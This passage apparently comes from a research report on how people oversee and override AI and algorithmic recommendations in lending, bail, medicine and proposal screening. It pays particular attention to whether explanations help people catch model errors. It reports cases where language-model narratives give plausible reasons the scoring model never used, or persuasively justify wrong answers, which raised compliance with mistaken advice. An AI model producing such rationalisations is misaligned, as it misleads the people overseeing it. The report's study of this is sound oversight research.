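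The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues explain that underwriters had an incentive to set rates too low because lenders were bidding against each other for the loans. They also describe a study by Liu (2022) of a different Chinese small-business lender, where a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers. The officers used less hard information than the model, combined it in simpler ways and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

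These studies compare a machine with people working alone, not with people reviewing its recommendations. An underwriter working alone has to do all the calculations, which is where people are weakest, while an overseer gets them from the model and needs only to add what it missed. Still, the same weaknesses can carry over into overrides. The officers at the lender Chen and colleagues studied had the AI's report, and they too did worse on complicated loans and under pressure to approve.

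A model's advantage may also depend on conditions staying stable. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared US car loans on either side of the credit scores at which lenders switched between human and automated underwriting. Default rates did not differ significantly before the Covid-19 pandemic, but afterwards the loans underwritten automatically defaulted more often.

Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans and lending less against the value of the car. Khoei argues that they knew things the models did not yet account for, such as which industries were likely to lay people off and how payment holidays had inflated some credit scores. Lenders also began to charge more for automated loans, which could explain part of the extra defaults.

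The lenders moved only a few more applications to human underwriters, because they were already busy and hiring more took time. A lender that wants human judgment in a crisis probably has to employ the underwriters beforehand, when they seem to add little.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

How much overrides help also depends on who makes them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and nearly 38,000 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

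Some judges are more lenient than others, so comparing their results directly would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm as if it had released the same share of defendants. Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem again), so the researchers estimated it from the records of more lenient judges who had received similar cases.

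The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The people they detained therefore seem to have been, if anything, slightly less risky than average, though the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points.

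The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so their success was not just luck. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and had similar years of experience, politics and demographics. The only background characteristic that clearly mattered was police work. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

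Both groups treated the information that the algorithm used in much the same way. They differed in what they did with everything else:

- The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact said much about risk. They were more likely to release defendants whose files noted aggravating factors, which did.
- The weaker judges set cash bail more often, without any information in the report about what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems.
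- After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed.
- In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, substance abuse and money.

These judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked questions. The Chinese loan officers had half an hour with each applicant. This difference may partly explain why overrides helped on average in one study and not in the other, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

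In the Wisconsin trial, the formula would have made more errors than the judge, but the extra errors were largely unnecessary cash bail. Angelova and colleagues compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm can't do worse than the judge by being too strict. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict with the trial's.

Outside pressure did not improve the judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behavior soon afterwards.

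### Information, bias, favor or fatigue?

An override is probably informative when the overseer can name a fact that the model didn't have and that bears on the outcome, especially if somebody can check that fact. The joinery's new contract meets all three conditions, since the invoices confirm it. A defendant's missing telephone number is a checkable fact that the algorithm didn't use, but it doesn't predict much. A promise of family support is relevant but hard to verify, which might be why its apparent value was less robust in the Chinese data.

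Bias, favor and fatigue are easier to see across many decisions than in a single file. If a lender assigns applications at random, officers should override the model about as often at 4:30 p.m. as at 2 p.m., and as often when they are behind on a target as when they are ahead. Suppose they approve 55% of the applicants the model refused on ordinary days, but 70% on the last day of the month. The applicants are much the same, so the extra 15 points must come from something else, most likely the target. The lender can detect this without waiting to see who repays.

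An agency could also give more discretion to overseers whose past overrides turned out well. The bail data suggest that this skill persists, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to assess most judges reliably, even with hundreds of cases for the average judge. Twenty overrides are therefore too few to assess an officer's skill.

Overrides are harder to evaluate at clearing houses, and applying any of this to them is extrapolation. A risk committee may override its margin model only a few times in several years, so reviewers can't learn much from its habits or success rate. They have to rely on the committee's stated reason, and the committee should cite something the model lacks, such as a coming referendum.

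## Do explanations improve decisions and trust on average?

In experiments, explanations of AI recommendations have made people's decisions only slightly more accurate on average, and some have made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Many systems provide explanations because an overseer who knows why a model made a recommendation should find it easier to spot what the model missed.

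### One recommendation explained in four ways

Suppose the joinery's lender scores firms from 0 to 100, and a firm needs 60 points to get the full amount it asked for. The joinery scores 54, so the model recommends $45,000 instead of $80,000. The loan officer might see any of these:

| Kind | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average firm 57; two loans repaid +9; nine years in business +6; low balances in March and April −14; existing debt −5; everything else +1; score 54 |
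| Counterfactual | The model would have recommended $80,000 if the firm owed $20,000 instead of $35,000 |
| Stated confidence | The model puts the chance that the firm would repay $80,000 at 81% |
| Narrative | The firm has a strong repayment record, but its cash flow weakened in spring because demand is falling. A smaller loan limits the risk. |

The officer learns from the feature attribution that the spring dip lowered the firm's score more than anything else, and can check the bank statements to confirm that the balances were that low. The numbers add up to the score, but they don't show why the balances fell or whether the dip should have lowered the score by 14 points. One widely used method, SHAP, calculates each number by averaging how much a fact changes the score when combined with different sets of the other facts, so the score without the dip would not necessarily be exactly 14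 points higher.

The counterfactual lets the officer check the debt figure and tell the owner what would have changed the result. But higher spring balances might also have lifted the score to 60, and the system happened to pick debt. An officer who saw only this explanation might ask about the debt and never hear about the hotels. The explanation also doesn't show that paying off $15,000 would make the firm more likely to repay.

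Researchers often study stated confidence alongside explanations, although it gives no reason for the recommendation. It can help the officer decide which files need more time. About 81% of firms given this figure should repay, and the lender can check this against its records, but only for loans it made. The officer can't use the figure to find what might be wrong with this particular file, and it doesn't account for the hotels' new contract.

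The narrative is the easiest to read, and the officer can compare each claim with the file. But when a language model writes the narrative after another model has calculated the score, it may give a plausible reason that the scoring model never used. Here the narrative wrongly cites falling demand, when the hotels are just paying later.

### When an explanation improves correction

An explanation improves correction only if it lowers acceptance of wrong recommendations more than it lowers acceptance of right ones, after weighting both for frequency and cost. Let *a* be the fall in acceptance of wrong recommendations and *b* the fall in acceptance of right ones. If *p*, *G* and *L* are again the model's accuracy, the harm avoided by fixing an error and the harm caused by introducing one, the explanation reduces total harm when

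(1 − *p*)*aG* > *pbL*

If the lender's model is right 90% of the time and all errors do equal harm, acceptance of wrong recommendations has to fall more than nine times as far as acceptance of right ones for an explanation to improve decisions. If an explanation lowers acceptance of wrong recommendations by ten percentage points and of right ones by two, officers fix ten more errors in 1,000 cases but introduce 18 more. The lender would still save money if the errors fixed were bad loans costing $20,000 each and the errors introduced were refusals of sound firms costing $3,000 each.

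Some explanations instead lead officers to accept more recommendations, which makes *a* and *b* negative. Overall accuracy can then rise even though officers catch fewer errors. Most experiments report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### Small gains over a recommendation alone

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people made decisions with two possible answers. He compared people who had an AI's recommendations and explanations with people who had no AI, and separately with people who had the recommendations but no explanations. Effects are in standard deviations, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individual results vary. Haag also rated the risk that flaws in each study's design or reporting had biased its result:

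| Studies | AI with explanations, compared with no AI | AI with explanations, compared with AI without them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | – | 0.28 |

If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect size of 0.52 would be a difference of about five points, and 0.09 would be a little under one. So most of the benefit seems to come from the recommendation, not the explanation.

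Even the 0.09 may be too high, because the studies with the most serious flaws found the largest gains from explanations. There were only four, but without them the average falls to 0.07, which could be due to chance. Typical flaws were vague accounts of how researchers assigned people to groups, and decisions to drop participants afterwards. The benefit of an AI with explanations over no AI doesn't depend on weak studies in this way.

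Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. He didn't analyze narratives separately. He also left out tasks where people choose an amount, so his results apply more directly to approving a loan than to setting its size. Applying them to the size of a margin requirement would be extrapolation.

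### Do a person and an AI beat the better of the two?

A lender also needs to know whether an officer with a model decides better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, again in standard deviations), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27).

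People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

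Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference, and suggested that researchers might pay less attention to them. Their evidence about explanations is weaker than Haag's because they compared experiments that also differed in other ways, such as tasks and participants, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment.

The same researchers have since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find and read new papers on generative AI. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern is similar. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone.

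This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone. But people can make such gains just by following a good AI more closely, so the result doesn't show that they got better at finding the AI's mistakes. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

### Learning from feedback

Participants in these experiments rarely find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers gave any participants the right answer after each case.

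When people got explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse with an AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

One plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. An officer who saw several firms repay after the model had marked them down for a seasonal dip would learn to question that reason. But only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly gave feedback to only some participants, so the studies with feedback might have produced better results for some other reason. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

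Loan officers have difficulty learning this way because feedback takes months and covers only approved loans. A lender could let officers practice on old loans and show them the outcome after each one. A bank's cash manager knows by the end of the day whether an urgent payment came up, so cash managers might learn from explanations more easily, but this is extrapolation.

### More trust without better judgment

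Explanations seem to be associated with slightly more trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, though results differed greatly between studies. This correlation means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

More trust is useful if people had been rejecting good advice, but it doesn't by itself help them tell good advice from bad. The officers in the earlier example correct 40% of the model's errors and wrongly override 5% of its right recommendations. Suppose an explanation makes them trust the model more, and these rates fall to 25% and 2%. If the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the officers now fix 25 errors instead of 40 and introduce 18 instead of 45, so the number of right decisions rises from 895 to 907.

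The officers' sensitivity has hardly changed, with a *d′* of about 1.4 in both cases, but they have become more reluctant to override. If the errors they fix are bad loans and the errors they introduce are refusals of sound firms, the lender loses $300,000 on 15 more bad loans and saves $81,000 on 27 fewer refusals, which leaves it $219,000 worse off even though the officers trust the model more and are more accurate.

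Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by accepting all its answers.

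### Narratives for laypeople and physicians

The clearest evidence on narrative explanations comes from a dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In one, 623 people with no medical background each looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each one showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

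All participants with AI help saw its prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images, and some read a narrative by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
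|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Narrative | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the narrative raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 10 of 12 cases, so the weighted net gain was 2.9 points (4.0 gained minus 1.1 lost). If these effects stayed the same, the narrative would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. It would also do more harm than good with this AI if the errors it added were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as those it prevented, which is quite possible when some of the errors are missed cancers.

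Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, but the narrative's extra harm when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. Xu and colleagues report that the narratives seldom invented features outright but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Laypeople trusted even the narratives that dermatologists had rated as poor.

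In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians suggested diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points and the narrative by 17.7, although the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Among physicians who read narratives, confidence tracked accuracy more closely than it did without the AI.

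Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, so the very small drop after wrong predictions is weak evidence of the resilience that Xu and colleagues see in it. Stronger evidence is that medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. If this is also true of lending, a narrative would be riskier for a new officer than for one who had already studied the file.

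Other recent experiments with prose explanations had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made participants rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, discussed earlier, brought a small gain but didn't help people reject wrong advice.

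Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave physicians radiology cases with a language model's diagnosis. Physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the standard output without an explanation, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers conclude that the steps helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. A physician can compare each step with the scan, which may be harder with a general justification.

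### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) assume, as Dell'Acqua does, that people check a recommendation only when it seems worth the effort. They argue that an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't make checking much easier. For example, when people had to answer questions about a passage, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

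Suppose catching an error is worth ten minutes of someone's effort, and the AI is wrong one time in five. Checking is then worth up to two minutes. If the person can only check by doing the task themselves, and that takes three minutes, they will accept the recommendation without checking. If an explanation lets them check in 30 seconds, they will check. But if the task takes only 20 seconds, they will check with or without an explanation.

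To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five online studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path didn't clearly change overreliance. In large mazes, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The researchers had expected an effect in medium-sized mazes too, so their account doesn't reliably predict how hard a task has to be before an explanation helps.

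The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But higher stakes didn't make final decisions more accurate in the experiments with hotel reviews and an invented bone disease. This may be because effort doesn't help much if you can't tell a fake review from a real one, whereas anyone can solve a maze with enough effort.

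A maze is an unusually favorable case because the explanation can prove the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. No explanation can prove that the joinery will repay its loan. The officer can quickly confirm that the balances were low and that the firm owes $35,000, but must still work out what those facts mean for repayment, which is most of the original task. Explanations in lending are therefore more likely to expose a wrong input than a wrong prediction.

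Some payment-system recommendations may be more like the maze, though these experiments didn't include any. When OpenAI's o3 advised on how much liquidity to secure, it badly understated the risk of having to borrow, and a cash manager would have had to redo the calculation to notice. A table of the bank's balance under every combination of payments would have let the manager quickly see that the bank would run short if the urgent payment came due and just one of the two incoming payments failed.

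## Why did explanations help in loan evaluation but not in innovation screening?

Explanations can help in one workplace and do harm in another, even when their average effect is near zero. In two papers on lending, evaluators made better use of an algorithm when they could see the reasons for its recommendations. But in a contest for health projects, written reasons made people follow an AI's recommendations more often without improving their choices.

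### Seventy facts and an explanation

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian company that makes very small loans. The experiment varied how much the company's evaluators knew about each applicant, whether they worked with a machine-learning model, and whether they saw an explanation of its assessment.

According to *Better together*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Arizona State University, where Lu works, some evaluators saw only 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history at other lenders. Others saw about 60 more, many of which loan officers rarely see. These included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant went to places such as malls and hospitals. The article gives these default rates:

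| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | – | 12.8% |
| People alone | About 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 facts | 5.2% |
| People with AI and explanations | About 70 facts | 3.1% |

Evaluators who had both 70 facts and explanations worked with the model to achieve a default rate about 40% lower than the model's alone. Those who had 70 facts but no explanations did not improve on the model's decisions, and neither did those who had explanations but only 12 facts. Evaluators with 12 facts and explained AI recommendations still had a default rate 2.5 percentage points lower than people working alone, but this could be simply because they followed the model, which made better decisions than people did.

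Lu and Zhang attribute the result to what they call active rethinking. Evaluators connected a feature that was new to them with others that had been overlooked, which sometimes let them correct the model's mistake. In a hypothetical example, the explanation shows that frequent hospital visits lowered an applicant's score. An evaluator with 70 facts can see that the applicant was at the hospital on 22 days last month and has a steady income, so the applicant probably works there. Without the explanation, the evaluator would have had no particular reason to look at hospital visits, and with only 12 facts, they would have had no record of them.

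Lu's account draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In this account, the extra facts made the task harder, which pushed evaluators to think deliberately, and the explanation gave them an example to follow. The experiment can't confirm this, because the 60 extra facts also gave evaluators more information about the applicant. Separating the effects of difficulty and information would require making the task harder without adding useful information.

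A default rate also leaves out the people who were refused. Suppose the model alone approves 1,000 applicants, of whom 52 default. Evaluators could lower the rate to about 3.1% by refusing 22 of those 52 and nobody else, or by refusing 27 of them along with 173 people who would have repaid. The default rates in the table would be the same in both cases, but if a default costs the lender $200 and refusing a sound applicant costs it $30, the first saves $4,400 and the second only $210.

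### When the model's reasons conflict

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a related paper, gives some reassurance on this point. It reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, by amounts that varied between these four conditions. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. If so, the evaluators were not just being stricter. But the two papers share two authors and have very similar designs, so they support each other less than unrelated studies would.

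Wang and colleagues trace the benefit to what they call algorithm self-contradiction, which occurs when the factors behind a recommendation don't fit together. For example, the explanation of the joinery's score could have listed two factors for March and April: more invoices than usual, which raised the score, and low bank balances, which lowered it by more. The first suggests that the business is growing, and the second that it is shrinking. The most likely way for both to be true is that customers are paying later, as the hotels were.

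The model might also recommend $45,000 for a bakery whose invoices and balances both fell, and here its reasons don't conflict. An officer who sees only the recommendations can't tell the two cases apart, and might raise the bakery's loan and leave the joinery's alone. An officer who sees the reasons is more likely to change the joinery's loan. Each officer overrides the model once.

This is roughly what Lu describes. Seeing the rationale didn't substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and more effective. To see how much that can matter, take a model that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and evaluators who override it 80 times:

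| | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rationale | 30 | 50 | 880 |
| With the rationale | 50 | 30 | 920 |

In this invented example, the evaluators' sensitivity (*d′*) rises from about 1.1 to 1.8, while their override rate stays at 8%.

The effect of disagreement was nonlinear, and evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too much made worse decisions. Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. This is a problem for the common idea that people and AI complement each other because they think differently. An evaluator who gives income more weight than the model does will disagree with it more often, but not necessarily when it is wrong.

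Self-contradiction may have been useful only because it flagged borderline cases. When strong factors point in opposite directions, they partly cancel out, which can leave the score close to the cutoff, where a model is usually least reliable. If so, evaluators might have done just as well by looking harder at every borderline score. The four conditions can't rule this out because they varied the information and the rationale but did not randomly assign contradictions to cases.

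### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Explanations had a different effect at MIT Solve, a platform that runs annual contests for social projects with up to $1 million in funding. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version of their study, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 228 people (72 experts and 156 community screeners) to decide which of 48 proposals submitted to the platform's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge were good enough to go on to the next stage.

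OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and, if it recommended failing, named the criterion the proposal didn't meet. Depending on the condition, screeners saw only this output (the "black box" condition), also read a rationale written by GPT-4, or had no AI help. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, assigned at random. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

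Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, or failing it on an objective criterion (one that depends on measurable facts), seeing the rationale made no detectable difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. But when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion (one that depends on opinion), screeners who saw the rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation.

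Lane and colleagues also tracked the screeners' mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed errors, but they acknowledge it is equally possible that screeners who already doubted the advice were looking for a reason to reject it.

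Later versions of the paper changed the conclusion about decision quality. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), reported that screeners in both AI conditions did better than people alone, but that adding a narrative rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. By late summer 2026, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues were reporting that only the bare recommendation improved decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newer version as finding that narratives increased compliance but did not improve decision quality.

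These two conclusions are closer than they sound. Suppose a bare recommendation raises accuracy by eight points and one with a rationale raises it by four, each with a margin of error of five. Only the bare recommendation then clearly beats people alone, but the four-point gap between the two could still be chance. All versions describe 228 evaluators, so the change probably comes from a different analysis rather than new participants. The safest reading is that adding a rationale brought no benefit over a bare recommendation, and it is now doubtful whether a recommendation with a rationale helped compared with no AI.

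*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by the technology firm Okoone, gives more figures from the newer version. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions. Those who never saw its advice reached the same answer 54% of the time, so the advice changed roughly a fifth of decisions. The rationale increased compliance mainly with recommendations to reject. As a result, fewer weak proposals passed, but substantially more good ones failed.

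If the rationales made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate, the AI must have been wrong in about half or more of the cases where a rationale changed someone's mind, because changing a pass-or-fail decision makes it either right or wrong. Wrongly failing a proposal was also harder to correct than wrongly passing one, since a failed proposal is normally out of the contest, while one that passes is reviewed again at the next stage.

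### Persuasive prose and known answers

The proposals had no known right answers, only expert opinions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 320 online participants, used questions with known answers. Half the participants judged whether people in old US census records earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course. They saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o was right about 67–69% of the time for students and 72–76% for incomes.

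Within each half, one group saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to make participants more likely to read it. Each participant judged six practice cases and then 20 more, and learned after each case whether they were right.

The results gave little support to the researchers' predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.44). Reliance rose most with the neutral explanation, the only one that differed significantly from the AI's prediction alone, and seemed to fall again with the extreme style. Participants may have found the extreme style unconvincing, and they also took longer to answer after reading it.

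Further analysis suggested why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The participants also got feedback, which Berger and colleagues suggested might make explanations more useful. It wasn't enough here, but participants had only 26 cases to learn which of the AI's reasons tended to go with mistakes, and the flat $5 payment gave them no financial reason to try.

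### Testing the possible reasons

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Loan evaluation | Proposal screening | Income and course results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Factors behind the algorithm's assessment | GPT-4's written rationale | GPT-4o's written explanation |
| What people could check | 12 or about 70 facts | The application | A short table of facts |
| Standard of correctness | Repayment | Opinions of four experts | Recorded outcomes |
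| Who decided | The lender's evaluators | Experts and community screeners | Online participants |
| Result of adding explanations | Better decisions with rich information | More compliance, no better decisions | More reliance, no clear change in accuracy |

Screeners' decisions were judged against the four experts' opinions, not known outcomes, so passing a proposal the experts disliked counted as wrong even if the project would have succeeded. The results could therefore undercount good overrides by people who saw something the experts didn't. But this can't be the main reason, because written explanations also failed to improve accuracy on incomes and course results, where the answers were on record. In the skin-cancer experiment, where the diagnoses were also known, laypeople did worse with a narrative when the AI was wrong.

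The difference may depend on whether people had time to use the information, but none of these experiments randomly gave some people more time than others. In a working-paper abstract reproduced on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025), the researchers link the screeners' reliance on GPT-4 to the mental load of rapid screening. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the load. The lending results also count against a simple version of this idea, because explanations helped only the evaluators who had 70 facts to read, which is more work than reading 12.

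**Expertise.** Lane and colleagues found the same effects among experts and non-experts, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain why the screeners deferred to the rationale. However, their experts were MIT Solve employees, sponsors and reviewers, and a sponsor may know the contest well without knowing much about health technology. The skin-disease experiments, which compared laypeople with physicians and medical students, suggest that subject knowledge does matter. A loan evaluator who has handled hundreds of applications may also be better able to notice an odd reason than a screener who sees 13 proposals.

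**Richness of information** is the reason with the best evidence within lending, because Lu and Zhang varied the amount of information and the explanations separately. It also fits the experiment on incomes and course results. Participants who judged students saw 12 facts about each one, as many as the lender's evaluators saw in the limited condition, and explanations didn't help in either case. But the screeners at MIT Solve had a lot of information, in the form of the application materials, and explanations still didn't help them. More information is useful only if some of it bears on the stated reason for a recommendation. An evaluator can check a claim about an applicant's income against the records, but a claim that a proposal isn't innovative enough is hard to check.

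**Format.** The lender's evaluators saw the factors behind a recommendation, while the screeners read prose. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides evidence against prose being the problem. In one of its experiments, 100 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on six of every ten items in both.

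On the puzzles, a written explanation brought no significant gain in accuracy over the AI's answer alone. People who read one corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% of those who instead saw how likely the AI considered each answer, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). On the logic questions, the results with written explanations were much better:

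| Logic questions | AI's answer alone | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Corrected the AI when it was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Right answers overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who saw the explanation beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. This is probably because the question and the explanation were both arguments in words, so readers could check one against the other. Someone reading about a visual pattern has to translate each sentence back into shapes, much like the people who had to trace written directions through a maze.

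The comparison isn't clean, because each group had only 20 people, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles while OpenAI's newer GPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy on the logic questions to only 55.5%, significantly less than GPT-5's explanations did, so an explanation's content matters as well as the task. Still, prose explanations don't always stop people from catching errors.

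### Consistency as a cue

The most promising reason for the difference is that some explanations let people see when something doesn't fit and others don't. Lane and colleagues (2025) found that screeners followed the AI more when its narrative was persuasive and its judgments were consistent across criteria. They suggest that screeners used coherence as a shortcut for deciding whether to accept the advice. Conversely, loan evaluators overrode the algorithm when its reasons conflicted. People in both settings may have trusted recommendations whose reasons were consistent with one another.

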